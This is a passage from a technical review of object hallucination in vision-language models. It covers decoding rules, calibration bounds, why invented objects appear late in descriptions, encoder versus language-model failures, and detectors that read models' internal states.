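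Changing the model can matter much more than changing the rule for choosing words. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) compares a base model with RLAIF-V, a version trained further on preferences between responses. Both used greedy decoding, and CHAIRi was 14.4 percent for the base model and 3.4 percent for RLAIF-V. The researchers then measured how much probability each model gave to the object words in the base model's 500 captions. Compared with the base model, RLAIF-V favoured the 3,177 mentions of real objects over the 534 mentions of invented ones by a wide margin, and this preference depended on having the right picture, so its probabilities had improved. It probably also says less, since in a related test it mentioned 68 percent of the objects in the pictures, compared with 80.5 percent for the base model.

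### Once the model has written "a"

Greedy decoding has a particular weakness in lists of objects because it chooses the article before the noun. Suppose that after "The image depicts a kitchen with an oven", the model gives a full stop a probability of 0.35 and a comma followed by "a" a probability of 0.65 (illustrative numbers that treat the comma and article as one token). Greedy decoding picks the comma and article. A noun then has to follow, perhaps after an adjective, so the model has to name another object.

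If "fridge" then has a probability of 0.26 and "toaster" 0.16, the continuation ", a fridge" has a probability of 0.65 × 0.26 = 0.17, and ", a toaster" has 0.10. The full stop was at least twice as probable as either. It wasn't chosen because the 0.65 for ", a" combines the probabilities of all the objects that might follow. A model can give a fairly high probability to a person mentioning something else in the kitchen, and still give a low probability to each particular object.

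Beam search with a width of two would keep both the version that ends with the full stop and the one that continues with the article. No single object gives the longer version a probability above 0.35, so without a correction for length, the search would return the shorter sentence, which doesn't mention a fridge. This may be one reason why beam search tends to lower CHAIR scores.

After the article "a", the model can still name something present, because "a counter" would be true of almost any kitchen. But the nouns for objects in the picture can rank far below the most probable token. *Revisit What You See* (2025) examines 190 places where greedy decoding produced an invented object. At least one object in the picture was among the 50 most probable tokens in 63.2 percent of cases, and among the top 500 in 95.8 percent. In the other 36.8 percent of cases, sampling from the top 50 could not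 have produced any object in the picture at that point.

These figures cover only objects with COCO labels and single-token names, so they would exclude "counter". Some of the real objects may also have been named earlier in the caption and so be unlikely to come up again. Sampling could still avoid the error by choosing an unlabelled object or a harmless adjective, but it would seldom replace the invented object with a labelled real one.

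Another option is to let the model go back and revise its text. *Generate, but Verify* trains models to mark phrases as reliable or doubtful as they write. If the probability of the "doubtful" mark exceeds a threshold, the program returns to an earlier point and samples again. The marked phrases include the article and any preposition, so the model can drop the whole phrase "with a fridge".

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the AMBER benchmark, the training alone reduced the share of invented objects from 7.8 to 7.2 percent, and adding resampling reduced it to 6.0 percent. Resampling also lowered the share of real objects mentioned from 53.2 to 51.0 percent. This method changes both the model and the rule for choosing words, but the drop from resampling shows that some errors are avoidable when the model can revise a whole phrase.

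### The most probable text can be a bad one

Beam search only approximates the most probable text, and research on translation suggests that finding it exactly would not always help. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search for a model that translated English into German. For more than half of the test sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search produced better translations because it usually failed to find the most probable one, even with a beam of 100.

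Stahlberg and Byrne took this as evidence of a serious fault in the model. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) blame the decoding rule instead. They found that samples from translation models matched the general statistics of human translations well, while beam search outputs departed from them. Even the most probable translation had such a low probability that they considered it essentially arbitrary. They recommend drawing many samples and choosing the one that agrees best with the others.

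The same problem could affect image descriptions. The most probable description might have no invented objects simply because it is very short.

Choosing by agreement would help with objects that appear in only a few samples, such as a phone with a probability of 8.8 percent. It would not help if most samples mentioned the same absent fridge, because their agreement would come from the same mistaken probabilities.

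### Whether a well-calibrated model has to hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some errors follow from good prediction. Their result concerns text-only models and arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone ate on a particular day. They call a model calibrated if the total probability of all the statements it gives about the same probability matches how often those statements occur in the source of the training data.

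The proof uses the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Their share is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact from the same source will be new. If 20 percent of the facts appear once, a calibrated model has to give a total probability of about 20 percent to facts it has never seen. It cannot tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. In simplified form, the result is

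rate of hallucination ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The bound applies to texts that a model produces by sampling. It does not apply directly to objects in a photograph, because the model does not need to have learned in training whether a particular kitchen has a fridge. The photograph usually shows whether a fridge is there, and a model that read it perfectly could be calibrated and never invent one.

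When a model cannot tell from the photograph whether an object is present, greedy decoding can name more absent objects than sampling does. In the previous section's example, the model could tell only that a fridge was 40 percent likely, and the correct probability for the word "fridge" was 0.26. Over 100 such kitchens, the model would write "fridge" about 26 times with sampling, and about 16 of those fridges would be absent. With greedy decoding, it would write "fridge" all 100 times, and about 60 would be absent.

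People would have invented no objects in their descriptions, so the model's lack of information is a fault even though its probabilities are calibrated. The rule for choosing words then increases or reduces the resulting errors. In that example, a toaster was certain to be present, so a rule that chose the object most likely to be present, instead of the word most likely to come next, would make no errors.

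### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025) extend the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They first relate writing valid text to the task of judging whether a given text is valid, using a test set that is half valid texts and half errors. Their bound is roughly

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid answers / number of wrong answers) − miscalibration.

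A model's POPE errors can't be put into this formula to predict how often it invents objects, because "judging" here means comparing the model's probability for a whole text with a threshold, which is different from asking it a question. The wrong texts in the test set are also random, whereas POPE's adversarial objects are deliberately plausible. The bound is useless for the POPE answers too. A yes-or-no question has one valid answer and one wrong one, so the ratio is 1 and the right side is positive only if the model judges worse than chance.

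Their second argument concerns grading, and more of it carries over to images. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A guess then earns

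p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, an error costs one point. Naming a fridge that has a 40 percent chance of being there would earn 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the model should leave it out.

POPE gives no credit for "I can't tell", so guessing is the better strategy. In a description, a model can leave out a doubtful object without stating any uncertainty. CHAIR rewards such omissions, perhaps too much, while scores based on similarity to human captions can reward a lucky guess.

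In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners before and after reinforcement learning on CIDEr, one of these resemblance scores. All five improved on CIDEr, but the share of captions with an invented object rose for three of them, stayed the same for one and fell for one. The largest rise was for TopDown, from 8.4 to 13.6 percent. The researchers suggest that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly. Another captioner was trained to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. Its CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3, and the share of its captions with an invented object fell from 10.7 to 8.2 percent.

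The reward also changed the effect of the decoding rule. After ordinary training, a beam of five gave lower CHAIR scores than narrower beams for every captioner tested. After reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a wider beam sometimes raised the scores. For the captioner Att2In, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 10.8 percent with a beam of one, which is greedy decoding, to 12.2 percent with a beam of five. A likely explanation is that training had made some captions with invented objects more probable, and the wider search was better at finding them.

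## Why invented objects tend to appear late in a description

Models invent more objects towards the end of a description than at the start. Rohrbach and colleagues noticed this in 2018 in captions that averaged nine words, where invented objects appeared at the sixth word on average. That is only one word past the middle, and a caption like "a cat sitting on a bed" has room for only one object near the beginning. Average caption length had no clear effect on hallucination, but these captions were all single sentences.

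### How strong the pattern is

Later models write whole paragraphs, in which the pattern is clearer. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, measured it with a position score, which they took from *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023):

position score = position of the object in the response / length of the response

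An object's score is its word position divided by the length of the description, so an object at word 90 of a 100-word description has a score of 0.9. In tests of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL on COCO photographs, a randomly chosen invented object had a higher score than a randomly chosen real one about 71 percent of the time for each model.

Human annotators found hallucinations mostly in the later parts of 16,000 descriptions by InstructBLIP, according to *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025). In *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, Han, Cho and Hong (2026) split LLaVA-1.5's captions into sentence-like claims. They always kept the first claim, then cut the caption off at the first later claim that was not sufficiently more probable given the image than given a blank input. Compared with ordinary greedy decoding, the share of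 captions with an invented object fell from 21.9 to 10.9 percent, which suggests that in about half of the captions with invented objects, every invented object came after the cut. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell less, from 7.1 to 5.8 percent, because the cuts also removed real objects. These results are indirect evidence about position, because the method chose where to cut by looking for doubtful claims.

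The very last objects in a description, however, are not especially likely to be invented. A position cutoff late enough to flag only 5 percent of LLaVA's real objects would have caught only 4.3 percent of its invented ones. This may be because LLaVA often ends with a sentence about the overall atmosphere that repeats objects it has already mentioned.

Longer outputs also contain more errors in total. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the maximum length of mPLUG-Owl's responses was raised from 128 to 1,024 tokens, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 33.1 to 37.0 percent. A language model judged the responses by reading human captions instead of seeing the images. It agreed with human annotators on only 57 percent of mPLUG-Owl's responses, so a rise of four points is weak evidence.

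Favero and colleagues provide better evidence. They asked LLaVA-7B to describe pictures either briefly or "in detail", and the detailed captions were about twice as long. The share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 8.1 percent in the brief captions to 10.1 percent in the detailed ones. Cover, the share of the picture's labelled objects that the caption mentions, rose from 53.3 to 71.1 percent. If correct mentions grew in proportion to Cover, about 16 percent of the additional objects were invented, about twice the rate in the brief captions.

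Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Why later objects are less reliable | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | The image has less influence as the text gets longer | Errors depend on how much text comes between the image and the word |
| Snowballing | One error makes others more likely | Blocking the first error prevents some later ones |
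| Completion | The model runs out of objects it can recognise but keeps describing | Errors come sooner when there is less left to describe |

### Fading of the image

Favero and colleagues had LLaVA caption COCO photographs and computed the PDM, the distance between its next-token probabilities with and without the image, at each position. As the captions grew longer, the average PDM fell and the number of invented objects rose. They estimate that the PDM decays at a rate of 0.016 per token, which would halve it about every 43 tokens.

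Another version of the measure considers only the model's top choice. It takes the token that ranks first with the image and finds that token's rank without the image. After about 30 generated tokens, the average rank was close to 1, so greedy decoding would usually have picked the same next token without the image.

A model can have a low PDM without making an error, because the text may already contain what the image could add. Suppose half of the photographs show kitchens and half show beaches, every kitchen has an oven, and the model always recognises the scene. Before the model names the scene, the text alone leaves "kitchen" and "beach" equally likely, but the photograph determines which is correct, so the PDM is 0.54. Once "kitchen" is in the text, the model can predict "oven" with or without the photograph, so the PDM is 0, even though the model used the image to identify the scene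 and made no error.

Any two quantities that change with position will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. A closer test would compare the PDM of real and invented objects at the same position.

*HaloProbe* compares attention to the image for real and invented objects at the same positions in a description. When a transformer computes a new token, it gives each earlier vector an attention weight, which determines how much that vector contributes. In 5,000 COCO descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image fell later in the description for both kinds of object. It was higher for real objects overall, but at most positions it was as high or higher for invented ones.

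Such a reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Suppose early objects have an image attention of 0.30 if they are real and 0.32 if they are invented, while late objects have 0.10 if real and 0.12 if invented. If 80 percent of real objects come early and 80 percent of invented ones come late, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. Real objects have the higher average only because more of them come early.

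This casts doubt on several findings that seem to support fading. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026), about 28 percent of the object words generated with the least attention to the image were invented, compared with 9 to 12 percent of those generated with more. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that hallucinated tokens cluster late in the output and where attention to the image is low. Neither result separates the effect of attention from that of position.

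Zheng and colleagues compared position and the image's share of attention as ways of detecting invented objects. As noted above, position ranks an invented object as more suspect than a real one about 71 percent of the time. The image's share of attention did so 64 percent of the time for MiniGPT-4, 57 percent for Qwen-VL and 45 percent for LLaVA-1.5, where chance is 50 percent. If late objects were unreliable because of low attention to the image, its share of attention should have detected invented objects better than this.

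Some of the decline in attention to the image also comes from the growing length of the text. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rise in LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR scores with length to the image's shrinking share of the input. With 500 image vectors and a 50-token prompt, for example, the image makes up 91 percent of the input at the start and 48 percent after the model has written 500 tokens. Attention weights add up to one, so the image's share of attention would fall even if the weight of each image vector relative to each text vector never changed.

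A result from the LSTM captioners also counts against the idea that models simply forget the image. LRCN received the image at every step and invented an object in 17.7 percent of its captions. A captioner called FC, which received the image only at the start, did so in 15.4 percent. Rohrbach and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that models with constant access to a coarse summary of the image may overfit to it. LSTMs work differently from transformers, so this is only indirect evidence about newer models.

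Ha and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5's captions, the probability of invented nouns rose only slightly with position in sentences beginning with "The", but sharply in all other sentences. Distance from the image therefore does not affect every sentence equally. The researchers suggest that "The" leads the model back to things it has already described. This fits the completion explanation, in which the errors come from introducing new objects, but it also fits fading, because a model that was no longer using the image could still copy earlier objects from its own text.

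### Errors that lead to more errors

Rohrbach and colleagues tested whether an invented object affects the rest of a caption. They ran the TopDown captioner twice with greedy decoding, and in the second run they gave a very low probability to every COCO object absent from the picture. The two captions were identical up to the first invented object, so any later difference resulted from that word. The words that followed differed 47.3 percent of the time. In some cases one invented object led to another, such as a cat leading to a chair or a dog to a frisbee.

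But when the two runs differ, the normal run is not always worse. In one example, the normal run produced "A cat laying on the ground with a frisbee", and the restricted run produced "A black and white animal laying on the ground". The animal was not a cat, but there was a frisbee, which the restricted run missed. The 47.3 percent therefore overstates how often one error caused another.

The term "snowballing" comes from research on text-only models. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that they often answered wrongly, and the models then justified their wrong answers with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. The models' earlier answers had led them to make false claims that they could otherwise often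 identify as false.

Something similar may happen with images. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* reports that models are more accurate when asked separately about the objects in their captions. However, the earlier comparison of POPE answers with captions found almost no cases where the two contradicted each other, so it is unclear how common this is.

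Snowballing also cannot explain the first invented object in a description. In the 2018 data, invented objects appeared at word 6 on average. Captions of nine words rarely have room for two inventions, so most of these objects were probably first errors. For longer texts, *Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025) describes a way to separate first errors from later errors that depend on them. GPT-4o finds the first error in each of 500 captions and classifies later ones by whether they depend on it. This method can identify food in an invented fridge as dependent on the fridge, but it cannot determine whether the model would have invented a chair without the earlier error.

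Deliberately introducing an error is a better test of cause and effect. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) puts a false statement about the image into a conversation and measures how much it changes the model's later answers. Such a test can show that errors spread, but to explain why they come late, researchers would also need to know how many late errors were caused by earlier ones.

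### Pressure to complete the description

Zheng and colleagues argue that a model begins with objects it can recognise and, when these run out, adds plausible ones to make the description complete. In one example, LLaVA describes a marina full of boats and continues, "In addition to the boats, there are a few people", although there were no people in the picture. The phrase "In addition to the boats" had already committed the model to naming something else.

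The completion explanation was tested in two ways. In the first test, 50 COCO photographs were cropped to the central third and their objects were labelled again by hand. Invented objects then appeared earlier in the descriptions, as the explanation predicts for pictures with less in them. But cropping also cuts objects in half and removes their surroundings, which could make the remaining objects harder to recognise.

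In the second test, the researchers left the images unchanged and added one or two true sentences about the image to the prompt, followed by a request for other details. The average position score of invented objects fell with one added sentence and fell further with two. They kept every prompt at four sentences, using filler where there was less description, so that the amount of text before the response stayed about the same.

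This result is the most useful for separating the three explanations. If errors depended only on how much text came between the image and the word, they should not have moved. Snowballing doesn't predict the change either, because the added sentences were true. The prompt had already covered the easy objects, so the model had less left to say and reached the doubtful ones sooner.

The test still has limitations. Asking for "other details" steers the model away from obvious objects more strongly than an ordinary request for a description does. All three models date from 2023. The position score measures only where the errors occur, so a lower score does not mean that the descriptions had more of them. The image's influence may also fade, although fading alone cannot explain the shift.

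Zheng and colleagues also used five different prompts to get descriptions of each image and checked whether the same invented objects came back. On average, objects that appeared in only one of the five responses made up about 30 percent of the invented objects, counting an object once for every response it appeared in. If we count each object only once, between 46 and 68 percent must have appeared in a single response, depending on how often the others recurred.

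That is still a lot of repetition, which suggests that many inventions are not random accidents of the preceding text. A model may infer a fridge from a kitchen however the description begins. But it could also mistake a tall white cupboard for a fridge each time, and a real object missing from COCO's labels would be counted as an error whenever the model named it. Recurrence is therefore better evidence against random drift than for completion.

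Their last finding concerns where the model attends within the image. For each object in a description, they made a map of the attention weights over the image, then measured how similar the maps of two objects were with the cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the lists of attention weights for the two objects. The similarity is 0 if the objects have no region in common and 1 if their weights have the same pattern. In an image with four regions, an oven with weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 and a toaster with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0 have a similarity of 0.01. Two invented objects with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 have a similarity of 0.96, because the attention for both is spread over the whole image.

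Pairs of invented objects in the same description had more similar maps than pairs of real ones. To detect invented objects, the researchers added "There is also" to the end of a finished description, which made the model name one more object, usually an invented one. They then looked for earlier objects whose maps were similar to that object's. This method ranked invented objects as more suspect than real ones 76 to 82 percent of the time, which is better than ranking objects by their position in the description.

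The model might spread its attention across the image because it has no particular region to draw on for an invented object. That would also explain how it can attend heavily to the image overall while naming an object the image doesn't support. But invented objects tend to appear close together near the end of a description, which could by itself make their attention maps similar. *HaloProbe* points to another possibility, that some image vectors attract attention from almost any token without providing useful information.

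### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so all three explanations predict problems for them. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that, across four benchmarks, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. The peak tended to be higher in larger models. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) describes a similar bias towards the reasoning text in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking.

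Attention to the image may not decline steadily. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) shows a case in which it dropped sharply when the model was very uncertain about the next token, just before a hallucinated passage. That looks more like a difficult moment in the reasoning than a gradual loss of the image.

*Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning models R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which does not reason at length. The reasoning models attended less to the image and hallucinated more on the AMBER benchmark. Their final answers usually contained an invented object if their reasoning did, and almost never if it didn't.

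*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in R1-Onevision's reasoning and in its answers. Of the model's attention to the image and the reasoning while it generated answers, less than 4 percent went to the image. Both results fit snowballing, but a difficult picture could also cause errors in the reasoning and the answer independently. To rule that out, researchers would have to correct the reasoning and see whether the answer improved.

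Ma and colleagues doubt that declining attention is the whole cause, since older models without long reasoning have the same problem. They divided the reasoning into steps and had GPT-5 label each one as normal or "divergent", meaning it relied on association, and three people checked the labels. Divergent steps had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones. This resembles the completion explanation, in which the model goes beyond what it can recognise. However, annotators may be more likely to call a step associative when it mentions something that is not in the picture, which would make the result partly circular.

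Some evidence suggests that shortening the reasoning helps. Fang and colleagues removed the least informative tenth of the tokens from models' own reasoning, then trained the models on the shortened reasoning with the original answers. Hallucinations fell noticeably, even though the training included no corrections. Cutting filler between the image and the answer should help if the image's influence fades as the text gets longer, but the extra training may have changed the models in other ways.

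The picture-swapping test by Shi and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that the amount of text is not the only factor. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking mostly failed to use a new picture while continuing its own reasoning, but it recovered when the user sent a new message asking it to look again. Some systems delete old reasoning between messages, which may explain part of the recovery. If the old reasoning was still there, the model used the picture better even though its context held more text.

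## Whether the model fails to see or fails to use what it sees

If a model mentions a fridge in a kitchen that has none, the fault could lie in the visual evidence or in the model's use of it. The image encoder may have produced vectors that would fit a kitchen with a fridge just as well. Or the vectors may clearly represent a kitchen without one, and the language model writes "fridge" anyway. The prior-times-evidence formula does not separate these cases. A better encoder could correct the first problem but would do little for the second.

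### Different pictures with nearly the same vector

LLaVA and many other open models use an encoder called CLIP. CLIP learned alongside a text encoder to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so it may lose details that captions rarely mention. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for such details by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from pictures alone. It looked for pairs of pictures whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. This gap suggests that the pictures differ visibly in a way that CLIP barely encodes.

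They used these pairs to build MMVP, a benchmark of 150 pairs with a simple question about each picture, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if both answers are correct, so random guessing would score 25 percent. LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all scored below that, while people answered 95.7 percent of the individual questions correctly. A model that cannot tell two pictures apart will tend to give the same answer for both, so it gets no credit when the correct answers differ. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar search of COCO to find pictures likely to cause hallucinations.

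Larger encoders of the same type, with up to five billion parameters, still struggled with seven of the nine kinds of detail in MMVP, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP also tended to do badly on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This may be because some kinds of question are harder for any model, so changing the encoder is a better test of whether it causes the errors. LLaVA did better on MMVP when the researchers combined CLIP's vectors with DINOv2's. The captioning experiments described earlier also support the view that missing evidence causes some errors, since encoders with smaller squares led to fewer invented objects.

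Two pictures can have nearly the same CLIP vector and still give the language model different information. CLIP summarises each picture in a single vector, but LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 vectors, one for each square of the picture. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested both models on pairs of photographs that differed in whether one object was to the left or right of another. CLIP matched both photographs to the right captions in 1.9 percent of pairs, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same encoder with the same weights, did so in 93.2 percent.

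Li and colleagues then trained a version of LLaVA that received only the summary vector. It scored 8.7 percent on these pairs, while a similarly trained version that received all the squares scored 68.9 percent. The encoder had therefore recorded the objects' positions, but the summary vector did not preserve them in a usable form. The gap was smaller on MMVP, where CLIP scored 14.0 percent and LLaVA scored 36.0 percent. LLaVA's low score could mean that the other details are missing from the squares too, or that the language model fails to use them.

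A language model can also make up for weak visual evidence. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked some of the attention that adds context to the image vectors in three CLIP-based models. The language models largely restored the lost performance, so a fault in the encoder's vectors does not always lead to a wrong answer.

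### What the encoder supports and what the model answers

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers a program can get from an encoder's vectors with those of a full vision-language model. In one task, a dot marks a point in the first picture, and the matching point is one of four lettered dots in the second. The program picks the option whose vector is most similar to the vector for the marked square. The full model receives the pictures and a question in words. The table shows the results for CLIP, the encoder that the full model connects to a language model called Vicuna.

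| Task | Program using CLIP's vectors | Full model | Full model with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Matching points in the same scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Judging which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Matching art styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
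| Finding the different 3D object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

The real pictures raised the full model's accuracy by more than three points only for art styles. Three widely used models, InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, also did worse than their own encoders.

The program has an advantage in this comparison because it is given the positions of the dots and a method for comparing them. For the question about distance, it also uses an extra network trained to estimate depth. The full model has to find the lettered dots and work out the task from the prompt. Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether the prompt was the problem by training up to ten extra vectors to put in front of it, but accuracy improved only slightly.

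They then tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Tuning the language model usually helped most. This left the encoder unchanged, so its vectors must already have contained evidence that the language model had not been using. This result supports the unused-evidence explanation more strongly than the table does, although matching points is quite different from naming the objects in a kitchen.

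Evidence from captions is closer to the case of the fridge. *Revisit What You See*, the source of the 190 invented objects discussed earlier, also compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores for present and absent objects. At every position in 500 captions, the researchers recorded the highest score among COCO objects in the picture and the highest among those not in it. They then repeated the measurement with the same captions but no image. The paper calls these scores probabilities, but their size suggests they are logits.

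| Positions in the captions | Image | Present objects | Absent objects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 24.49 | 20.24 | +4.25 |
| All | No | 21.83 | 22.66 | −0.83 |
| Where the model invented an object | Yes | 32.00 | 36.44 | −4.44 |
| Where the model invented an object | No | 30.26 | 35.23 | −4.97 |

Across all positions, present objects ranked above absent ones when the model had the image, and the order reversed when the image was removed. At positions where the model invented an object, absent objects ranked higher with or without the image. The researchers conclude that the model has the right visual information at these positions but that the language prior can override it.

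The image improved the standing of present objects by 5.08 points across all positions, but by only 0.53 points where the model invented an object. This could mean either that the language model made little use of strong evidence at those positions or that the evidence there was weak.

Finding correct words among the top candidates does not settle the question either. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 writes "person" while "mountain", "landscape" and "painting" are among its five most probable words. The model clearly received evidence of a mountain, but evidence of a mountain does not indicate that no person is there.

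### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers also look for visual evidence inside the model. One method adds up the attention weights from a new token to the image vectors. Each attention layer has several "heads", which compute separate sets of weights, so the total can differ between heads and between layers.

Another method, called the logit lens, translates image vectors into words. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies its last vector, h, by a matrix, W, to get the logits for the next token. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the vector for a square of the image:

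probabilities = softmax(W × h)

If "toaster" is the top-ranked word for an image square showing the counter, the model's vector for that square resembles the vectors that lead it to write "toaster". The top word depends on which words are allowed. *Revisit What You See* found that it named an object in the picture for only 2.0 percent of image vectors when the whole vocabulary was allowed. With only 176 object words allowed, the share rose to 40.4 percent, far above chance.

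*Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined both methods to study LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers. Attention from object words to the image was high from about layer 5 to layer 26. The logit lens mostly produced words unrelated to the squares in layers 5 to 18, but in layers 19 to 26 the words began to match what the squares showed. Jiang and colleagues infer that the model first gathers visual information and then interprets it.

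Visual information may also fade in the last layers. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the image vectors became more useful for outlining objects over the first two thirds of the language model, then much less useful. But the model may not have lost the useful information, since attention may already have copied it from the image positions to the text positions.

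The third method is to train a classifier, often called a probe, on the model's internal vectors. If the probe can predict a fact about new images, the vectors contain information about that fact. Ben-Levi and colleagues used this method to study mirages.

### Detecting invented objects from the inside

Several research groups have used these methods to detect invented objects. They usually report the AUROC, the measure used earlier to test position in a description. It measures how often a detector ranks an invented object as more suspect than a real one. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

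Jiang and colleagues used the model's total attention to the image in layers 5 to 18, averaged over the heads, to distinguish real objects from invented ones. This attention was higher for real objects, and the AUROC was about 74 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Park and Li (2025), in *GLSIM*, compare the vector at an object's name with two others. A local score measures its average similarity to the image vectors that the logit lens links most strongly to that object. A global score measures its similarity to the vector at the end of the prompt, which summarises the scene. The final score is

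score = w × global + (1 − w) × local,

where a w of about 0.6 worked best.

Suppose a model describes a photo of a birthday party and mentions a cake and a dining table, but only the cake is there. As an illustration, both might have a global score of 0.8 because both fit the scene, while the cake's local score might be 0.7 and the table's 0.1. The final scores would be 0.76 and 0.52, and a threshold between them would flag the table. The global score helps when part of the picture resembles the invented object. In one of Park and Li's examples, a model reports a handbag next to a motorcycle, probably because the motorcycle's leather seat resembles one.

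Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, trained a classifier on how much attention each head gives to the image and to the first token of the input. The first token is an "attention sink", which receives a lot of attention whatever the content. When a model invents an object, some heads give more attention to the sink and others less, so averaging over all the heads hides the pattern. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the classifier uses 2,048 attention values, plus three measures of the model's confidence.

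The table compares the detectors on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three rows come from tests by Park and Li, and the last comes from the July 2026 test by Yang and colleagues.

| Detector | AUROC on COCO | AUROC on Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the object's name | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| Attention in layers 5 to 18 | 74.7% | 64.9% |
| GLSim | 83.7% | 72.6% |
| Grounding signature | 93.5% | Not reported |

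GLSim scored 83 to 87 percent on COCO for LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, and 70 to 75 percent on Objects365. The grounding signature scored 92.7 to 93.9 percent on six versions of LLaVA, Qwen, InstructBLIP and Shikra, with a separate classifier for each. The last row of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the grounding signature was trained on thousands of labelled objects and GLSim needs no such training.

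Some of this accuracy does not come from visual evidence. Yang and colleagues found that an object's type and its position in the caption were enough to distinguish real from invented objects with an AUROC of 79.4 percent, higher than attention in layers 5 to 18 achieved in the other test. Among objects of the same type at similar positions, the grounding signature still reached 88.2 percent. The model's internal states therefore differ between real and invented objects in ways that type and position do not explain.

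### Information that is readable but unused

A detector can succeed by reading information that has no effect on the text. Suppose a model's internal state consisted of two numbers, *a* and *b*, where *a* is 1 if the kitchen has a fridge and 0 if it does not, and the logit for "fridge" is 3 × *b*. A classifier that reads *a* would catch every invented fridge, yet changing *a* would not change the text. Ben-Levi and colleagues' classifiers for mirages may likewise read information that does not affect the output. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

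Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures of random closed curves. One curve in the first picture was marked, and the model had to find its exact copy among four lettered curves in the second. It chose the right letter 41 percent of the time. A classifier trained on the model's vectors at the position where it gives its answer reached 64 percent, so the right answer could often be read from those vectors when the model gave a wrong one.

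Zhang then removed the part of the vector that the classifier relied on, or doubled or quadrupled its strength. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so the model does not seem to have used this information. However, even a more direct push towards a different letter at the same point changed the answer on less than 4 percent of the questions. The result is less conclusive because the model's answers were hard to change from that point at all.

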